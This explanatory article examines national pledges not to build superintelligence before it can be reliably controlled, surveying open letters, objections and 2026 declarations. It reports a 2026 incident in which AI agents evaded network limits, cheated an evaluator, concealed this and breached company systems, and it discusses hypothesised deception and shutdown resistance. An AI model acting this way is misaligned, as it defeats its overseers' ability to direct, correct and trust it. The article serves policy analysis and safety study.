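# National pledges not to build superintelligence before it can be reliably controlled

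## What a national pledge on superintelligence is

A superintelligence pledge is a state's public declaration that it will not build superintelligence, or let anyone under its authority build it, until people can reliably control it. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Scientists, public figures and campaign groups have asked for limits of this kind since 2023, most prominently in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. A national pledge is one form such a limit could take. As of December 2026, leaders speak of keeping AI under human control, but two joint texts from that autumn, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contain no promise to forgo superintelligence.

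### Superintelligence, control and loss of control

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of systems working together, that would do better than the best people at nearly everything that takes thought, including science, programming, persuasion and planning. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, but they aren't considered superintelligent because they can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, which would perform at about human level across the same range of tasks, would probably come earlier.

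People disagree about the exact definition of superintelligence. The 2025 Statement describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. On a strict reading, a system that could outthink any government but was worse than people at one obscure cognitive task would meet the Statement's definition but not the paper's.

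The terminology in US government documents can also mislead readers. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A federal report on SI may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

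Reliable control means that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, and have enough evidence of this to depend on it. Directing a system means getting it to pursue the goal its operators intended. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after something goes wrong, without the system working around the change. Once people stop a system, it must stay stopped. Passing every test is not enough to show reliable control, because the system's makers may still be unable to say how it would act in a new situation.

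Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer do these things. Official definitions agree on this but differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the wording used in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

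The difference affects how to classify an incident from 2026. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, but people stopped the activity, so it doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition. It comes closer to fitting the panel's wording, because for a time nobody was reliably constraining the agents, though the panel itself treats the incident as a warning of one route to loss of control.

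### Why some researchers want control to come first

The argument starts from how developers make these systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical values, sometimes trillions, instead of engineers writing the AI model's behaviour line by line. The inner workings of the resulting model are largely not understood, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust the values by hand to give it a particular goal. The model may turn out misaligned, behaving in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

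Two experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show how this can happen. In one, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often. The systems had learned to win approval, which the feedback rewarded as a proxy for correctness. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

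Developers can usually notice such faults in a weak system and try again. The fear is that this will stop working once a system is more capable than the people overseeing it. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown, because correction would stop it from pursuing its goal. A superintelligence would presumably be better at hiding the fault than people are at finding it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Such a system might cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to keep people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

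They also worry that AI could far surpass human ability before safety work is finished. If AI takes over the research that produces its more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, it might reach that level within months or a few years of first being able to do this research.

All this remains a hypothesis, and experts disagree widely about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says three things would have to coincide: AI with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think that AI will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but at too low a level to undermine human control. By September, Yoshua Bengio,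 the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside any laboratory in the summer's incident.

Estimates of the danger are opinions, and they vary. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The UN panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio made the more modest claim that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A government can pledge to wait solely because there is no such guarantee, without believing that catastrophe is likely.

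### Declaration, treaty, law and company promise

A superintelligence pledge is a declaration, which is a government's own statement of what it will or will not do. Several leaders can sign the same declaration, but each speaks for their own state, and they need not take on duties towards one another.

In a treaty, states take on obligations to each other, often with rules for inspections and for responding to violations. Scher and colleagues drafted one for superintelligence, and its provisions show how much more a treaty involves than a declaration. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing power (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have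 continuing access to the chips, and members could impose sanctions on states that refused to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A domestic law binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and its courts can punish those who break it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills of this sort in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).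 Such a law is separate from a declaration to other states. A president may announce restraint while companies at home remain legally free to build superintelligence, and a parliament may pass a ban that its government never offers to other states as a commitment.

A company's promise binds at most the company, so it is not a national pledge. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American technology and AI companies signed a "morally binding" Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which they agreed to keep internal controls over their AI and to work with outside auditors. TechSpot found no mention of any consequence for breaking it, and companies could apparently choose their own evaluators. President Trump also signed, but this did not make it an American pledge on superintelligence, because the undertakings were the companies' own. Nine governments and nine companies signed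 the Paris Declaration, so a reader has to check each clause to see who undertakes what.

A great advantage of a declaration is speed, since a head of government can make one in an afternoon without persuading a partner or finishing a negotiation. This is useful when an agreement looks distant. During the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026), but another government could still have made its own pledge the next day.

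The lack of negotiation also makes these pledges weak, because no other state has agreed on how to check compliance or what should follow a breach. Some declarations can still bind a state under international law. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris text lacked enforcement. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but asked every country for measures that require domestic law: licences for AI developers, liability for harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and a market ban on companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

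A declaration by one state also leaves every other state free to continue AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Six questions for any pledge

Suppose that the government of Estmark, an invented country, issues this statement:

> Estmark will not build superintelligence, and will not allow any company on its soil to build it, until our National AI Institute confirms that people can reliably control it. We invite all nations to do the same.

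The wording sounds firm. To find out how much Estmark has committed itself to, an outsider would need answers to six questions.

1. What does the state give up? Estmark names superintelligence without defining it. A laboratory there could build AI that does AI research, one step short of the forbidden thing, and claim truthfully that it had kept the pledge. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before AI can automate that research, because the remaining distance might then pass very quickly.

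2. Until when? The lifting condition, meaning what must be true before the restraint ends, is that people can reliably control superintelligence. Estmark cannot test this directly without building one, so its evidence would have to come from weaker systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that stopping the agents in the 2026 incident is no assurance of control over more capable ones. Estmark also leaves out the public, whereas the 2025 Statement makes strong public buy-in a second condition.

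3. Who judges? Estmark's judging body is its own National AI Institute. If the government appoints the director and sets the budget, it can end the restraint whenever it likes by leaning on one office. Foreign scientists on the panel, or a requirement to publish the evidence, would make that harder.

4. Whom does it bind at home? The statement covers the state and companies "on its soil". An Estmark company might rent a data centre abroad and train its model there. Even at home, a company could probably ignore the pledge until parliament put it into law, because a promise that a government makes to the world does not usually create a duty for private firms.

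5. Why should rivals believe it? If Estmark has no company near the front of AI development, it has given up something it was unlikely to build, and rivals learn little from the gesture. If it does have one, they may suspect a trick to slow them down while Estmark catches up or pulls ahead. So far the government has closed no project and opened no data centre to visitors, and an insincere government could have issued the same words at the same price.

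6. How would a breach show? Estmark offers no reports, no inspections and no protection for an employee who speaks out. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which would give inspectors something to count. Better algorithms can also make AI more capable, though, and they need no new building full of hardware. For that kind of research Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

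## Public calls for a halt since 2023

Estmark is invented, but its statement resembles wording that scientists and campaigners have published. Since March 2023 they have issued a series of open letters calling for a halt, or at least a slowdown, in building the most powerful AI. The letters are not binding, but a government writing a superintelligence pledge would probably borrow from them. Each is therefore worth reading as a draft pledge, with attention to who should hold back, from what, and until when.

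### From a six-month pause to red lines

The first of these appeals, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Governments were to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The organisers' *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

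As a draft pledge, the letter lacks a condition for ending the pause. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but they didn't apply this test to the pause, which had only a minimum length. A laboratory could have paused for six months and then resumed training without agreeing to any protocol.

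More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute listed Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the most prominent signatories, along with Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No AI laboratory paused in response. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the laboratories, and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". By September the institute was publishing signatories' demands for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

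Some people who feared superintelligence had refused to sign the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium was better than none but asked for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gave another reason in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thought the letter deeply flawed but was at first glad it existed, and later said he had been wrong to be glad. For years afterwards, he wrote, opponents used it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause.

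In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asked for much less. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not specify who should act or what they should do, so a state could endorse it and still build superintelligence. The lack of specific demands probably helps explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

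The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023, produced more specific texts. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. These covered deception, seeking power, serious cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. A pledge with the same approval clause could allow recursive self-improvement if a manager at an AI company can give the approval. Still, the statement showed that scientists from the two leading AI powers could agree on a list of red lines.

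The French group CeSIA and other organisers launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The red lines would have no expiry date. The signatories gave examples of possible red lines but left the choice to governments, so a state could have supported the call without saying anything about superintelligence.

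### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban specifically on superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. The public must strongly support lifting it, and there must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the statement on 22 October.

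The demand comes with only a short paragraph of context, which says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, and that the feared consequences range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It also says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Wide agreement becomes common knowledge only when people know that others agree. People who share a worry may each stay quiet because they think they are alone, and a public list of names shows them that they are not.

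The pause letter asked for a six-month pause, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until certain conditions are met. The statement doesn't name who should act, but it is in effect addressed to governments rather than laboratories, because only a public authority can prohibit development.

The range of signatories was unusually wide. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the papal AI adviser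 Paolo Benanti; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry and Meghan.

The institute released a US poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The reported answers don't fully support his claim, since someone can want regulation without opposing superintelligence.

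Signature counts vary by date and source. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 on launch day, Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave more than 50,000. A July 2026 copy of the institute's page for the statement shows 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's own list of open letters gives 134,015 without explaining the difference. The lower of these last two figures is safer to cite.

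Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 sentence but were not among the signatories at the launch. Their absence is weak evidence of what they thought, since few people explain why they don't sign something, but a prohibition would have applied to their companies' work, while the 2023 sentence required nothing of them. Some non-signers did explain their objections, which bear directly on how a state should word a pledge.

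### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that people could sign it comfortably because nobody had spelled out the policy, and that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

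Mowshowitz, who had signed, collected the replies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended declaring an aim before working out a plan, arguing that people are more likely to draw up plans once they know others care. Tegmark pointed to child labour, saying campaigners were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

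Tegmark's comparison works for a petition, because campaigners could leave the definitions to legislators, who would have to settle them before anything changed. A state making a pledge has to settle the definitions itself.

The statement's supporters describe it in different ways. The text concerns AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's press release uses the word "most", a threshold that AI would reach sooner. The statement calls for a prohibition, yet Russell, who signed it, said in the same release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A government could quote Russell to claim that the signatories wanted only ordinary safety regulation.

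Ball's more serious objection, as the Marketing AI Institute explains it, is that a ban would end by giving a few governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. As with Estmark's pledge, nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, so a prohibition that ends with such a proof needs an approved place to build it. Governments would presumably run that place, and they already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence. Ball called this arrangement "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

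Ball's critics disputed different steps of his argument. A commentator whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon replied that states ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but thought people could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. He also objected that Ball allowed for only two outcomes, a world authority with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as somebody can make it.

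Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried about the "until proven safe" condition because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that the drafters had probably added that condition as a concession to people like Ball.

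The exchange shows that the difficulty lies in the condition for lifting the prohibition. If researchers can gather enough evidence from weaker systems, no government needs an approved project to build superintelligence, and the first step of Ball's argument is wrong. If they can't, the prohibition either lasts forever or ends in something like the project he fears. A state that copied the statement's wording would have the same problem. It would also have to say who decides whether the condition has been met and who enforces the prohibition, which the signatories did not.

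One of Mowshowitz's readers raised a different worry, that no technology from fire to the mobile phone ever met conditions like these. On that view, the statement is a way to hold back AI in general, more or less permanently. Its defenders answer that it does not restrict other AI. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI already helps to diagnose disease and speed up science without superintelligence. Mowshowitz added that the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would hardly affect development before then. That reply was stronger in October 2025 than it is now, because once companies believe they are close to automating AI research, a ban that covers the steps just before superintelligence affects their work immediately.

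### The campaigns of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it "can" be done safely. The October text set the same two conditions but used "will" instead of "can". Scientists might well agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. In that case, the prohibition could end under the March wording but would stay in place under the October wording. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition behind the declaration included faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations.

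Other appeals that year asked for delay. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan in July to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 had signed by the time Nolan wrote *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei signed this one, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research because, they said, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

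In 2023 outsiders asked the AI laboratories to stop. Later, the laboratories' own staff asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down, but did not ask for an actual slowdown. The US could grant this request in full by funding research into verification and coordination, without ever pausing AI development.

Supporters of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign that online video creators ran with the Center for AI Safety in autumn 2026, sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Further down the page, the campaigners also back the stronger demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree, and they propose an international watchdog. A politician who counts the signatures as votes for a prohibition would therefore overstate what supporters signed.

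Attention was also moving from superintelligence to recursive self-improvement, the process that might produce it. On 28 September, just after heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier AI, the Future of Life Institute's policy director responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), demanding immediate limits on companies' use of this process. *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November condemned one company for racing towards recursively self-improving AI but did not ask for a general halt.

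Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has made the most detailed proposal for who should do what. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asked the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement with verification. Each member would keep its own territory free of superintelligence projects, and members would jointly use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build one. The members would thus be the enforcer that the October statement lacks, without needing a joint government laboratory, although the strongest would presumably decide whom to punish. Miotti set no condition for lifting the ban because he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026),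 published in Time in September, he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

| Call | Who should act | What they should do | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Extinction-risk sentence, May 2023 | Nobody named | Treat the risk as a global priority | No end given |
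| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Governments and developers | Keep AI from crossing listed lines, such as self-improvement without human approval | No end given |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | Agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | No end given for the limits |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named, but in effect governments | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
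| AI employees' statement, July 2026 | The US government | Support work on tools for pacing automated AI research | No halt requested |
| Video creators' campaign, autumn 2026 | Governments, together | Slow AI development worldwide | No end given |
| Miotti's articles, June and September 2026 | The United States first in June, governments generally in September | Prohibit superintelligence | No end given |

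The appeals closest to a national pledge came from Britain. In June 2026 a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, proposed that the UK first prohibit the development of superintelligence on British soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. It argued that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. In their September letter, British MPs and peers supported Sobel's ban and also wanted Prime Minister Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

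Burnham's government refused, but the request had more substance than Estmark's statement because a British ban would restrain Google DeepMind, a leading developer headquartered in London that might otherwise build superintelligence. DeepMind's American owner could still move the work abroad.

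## What governments have said and signed

Burnham's government rejected a ban, but Britain and dozens of other states have signed declarations on advanced AI since 2023. The texts below cover testing, incident reporting and human control. None commits a government not to build superintelligence, though some contain parts that a pledge could use.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop safety policies at home. The declaration did not restrict research, so a state could do all of this and still try to build superintelligence.

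At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed a more demanding text. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This is closer in form to a superintelligence pledge than anything the governments signed, because it is a promise not to build something until a condition is met. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

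Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit to work on identifying thresholds for severe AI risk. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

### The September 2026 call for control

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's opening week, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Finland's president published a list that day of 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. They include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

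Reports differ on how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, while Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gave 22. The counts probably differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the number of names is higher than the number of countries.

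Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. Most of the companies that might build superintelligence are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind is in London, so the call came largely from governments with no such company in their countries.

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They set out the principle that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

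This sentence describes a result that the leaders want. A superintelligence pledge would also restrict the work that might endanger that result. A government that sincerely expected its laboratories to control a superintelligence could sign the sentence and let them build one. If the government were wrong, nobody could show that it had broken its word until people had already lost control.

The leaders made three requests instead of closing this gap, which they could have done with a line such as "Until independent experts confirm that people can control superintelligence, our governments will not build it or let anyone in our countries build it."

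The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can require an unwilling company to test its models, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law. Testing before deployment may also come late, because by then the company has trained the model and may have used it internally for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer did so during OpenAI's training and tests, so a check before release would not have prevented the break-in.

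The leaders also asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Shared reports would help outsiders notice when a state's controls had failed. They would probably do less to expose a secret project, since a government hiding one would also hide its accidents.

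The leaders' last request is the most useful to anyone drafting a pledge. It asks UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution might become a more independent judge than Estmark's own institute. But the leaders gave no thresholds or date, and they didn't specify what states should do once convened, so a meeting could end in a halt or in another declaration.

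The largest AI powers have not signed the call, but its signatories still have some influence over foreign developers. The European Commission and the EU members on the list help write the rules that companies must follow to sell in one of the world's largest markets. The signatories do not use this influence in the call, which other leaders can still sign.

### The United Nations and the American position

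In his farewell address to world leaders at the General Assembly that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, as Aguirre reported. This goes further than the September call, because pacing concerns how fast developers make AI more capable, while the call's requests concern how they test and oversee it. However, Guterres cannot commit any state, and a government could slow its companies down without ruling out that they eventually build superintelligence. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls at the Assembly.

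Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments could grant all three requests while their companies kept trying to build superintelligence.

The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on the technology, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Kratsios also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20, the group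 of large economies, not to govern AI.

This is a serious obstacle to the institution that the September signatories wanted. The institution could set standards and convene its members without the United States, but it would have no access to American laboratories unless the US government or the companies agreed.

The objection to global governance doesn't by itself rule out an American superintelligence pledge, because a state can refuse foreign supervision and still restrain itself through its own safety laws. But Trump also had reservations about restraint at home. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

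### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, seven weeks after the September call, governments and companies signed a joint text in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. Germany, Spain, Singapore and most of the other September signatories are missing from the Canadian list.

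The same list has ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, for which Bengio signed. Another published count gives nine governments and nine companies. The text was still open to new endorsements, which could explain why that count has more governments but not why it has one fewer company.

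The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named dangers from misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Loss of control is the danger that a superintelligence pledge is meant to address.

They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. It could hold stress-test results or methods for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This would help a future judging body, which would need comparable evidence from many laboratories. But this commitment does not require a developer to stop after publishing a bad result. An evaluator could report that a model hides its actions from its overseers,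 and the company could still train a more capable one. Limiting publication to non-sensitive findings leaves another gap, because the most alarming findings may also be the ones that a company or a security service wants to keep secret.

The signatories also promised to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance together with independent outside evaluators. The standards would apply "across the model lifecycle", so they could cover training as well as release. On this point the Paris text is stronger than the September call, which asked only for tests before deployment.

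This commitment restrains signatories only as much as the standards do. If the Dutch government forbade training superintelligence until independent experts had confirmed that people could control it, the declaration would commit signatories to comply with that ban, but in a country that has only a standard for labelling AI-generated images, they have promised to comply only with that. The main authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is presumably the American government, which is not on the Canadian list of signatories.

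CeSIA's complaint about enforcement is therefore fair, but an enforcement clause alone would not have made the declaration a pledge not to build superintelligence before it can be reliably controlled. The signatories would also have had to agree on a standard that prevents anyone from building it until then.

### The Washington summit

The United States and China are on neither the September list nor the Canadian one, but they have dealt with each other directly. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The previous official talks on AI were in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the two-year gap remarkable given how fast the technology was developing.

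On a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments nevertheless set up a regular dialogue about AI and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to incidents.

The two governments published separate accounts with nearly the same wording. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. Both governments promised the next exchange, "by" November 2026 in the White House version and "in" November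 in China's.

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term for AI, but China's readout used "AI" throughout. The governments had arranged to talk about AI in general but had not opened negotiations on whether to build superintelligence.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is not among the eight outcomes in China's own readout. Even with such an agreement, the two governments could cooperate against criminals who misuse AI while each made its own AI as capable as possible.

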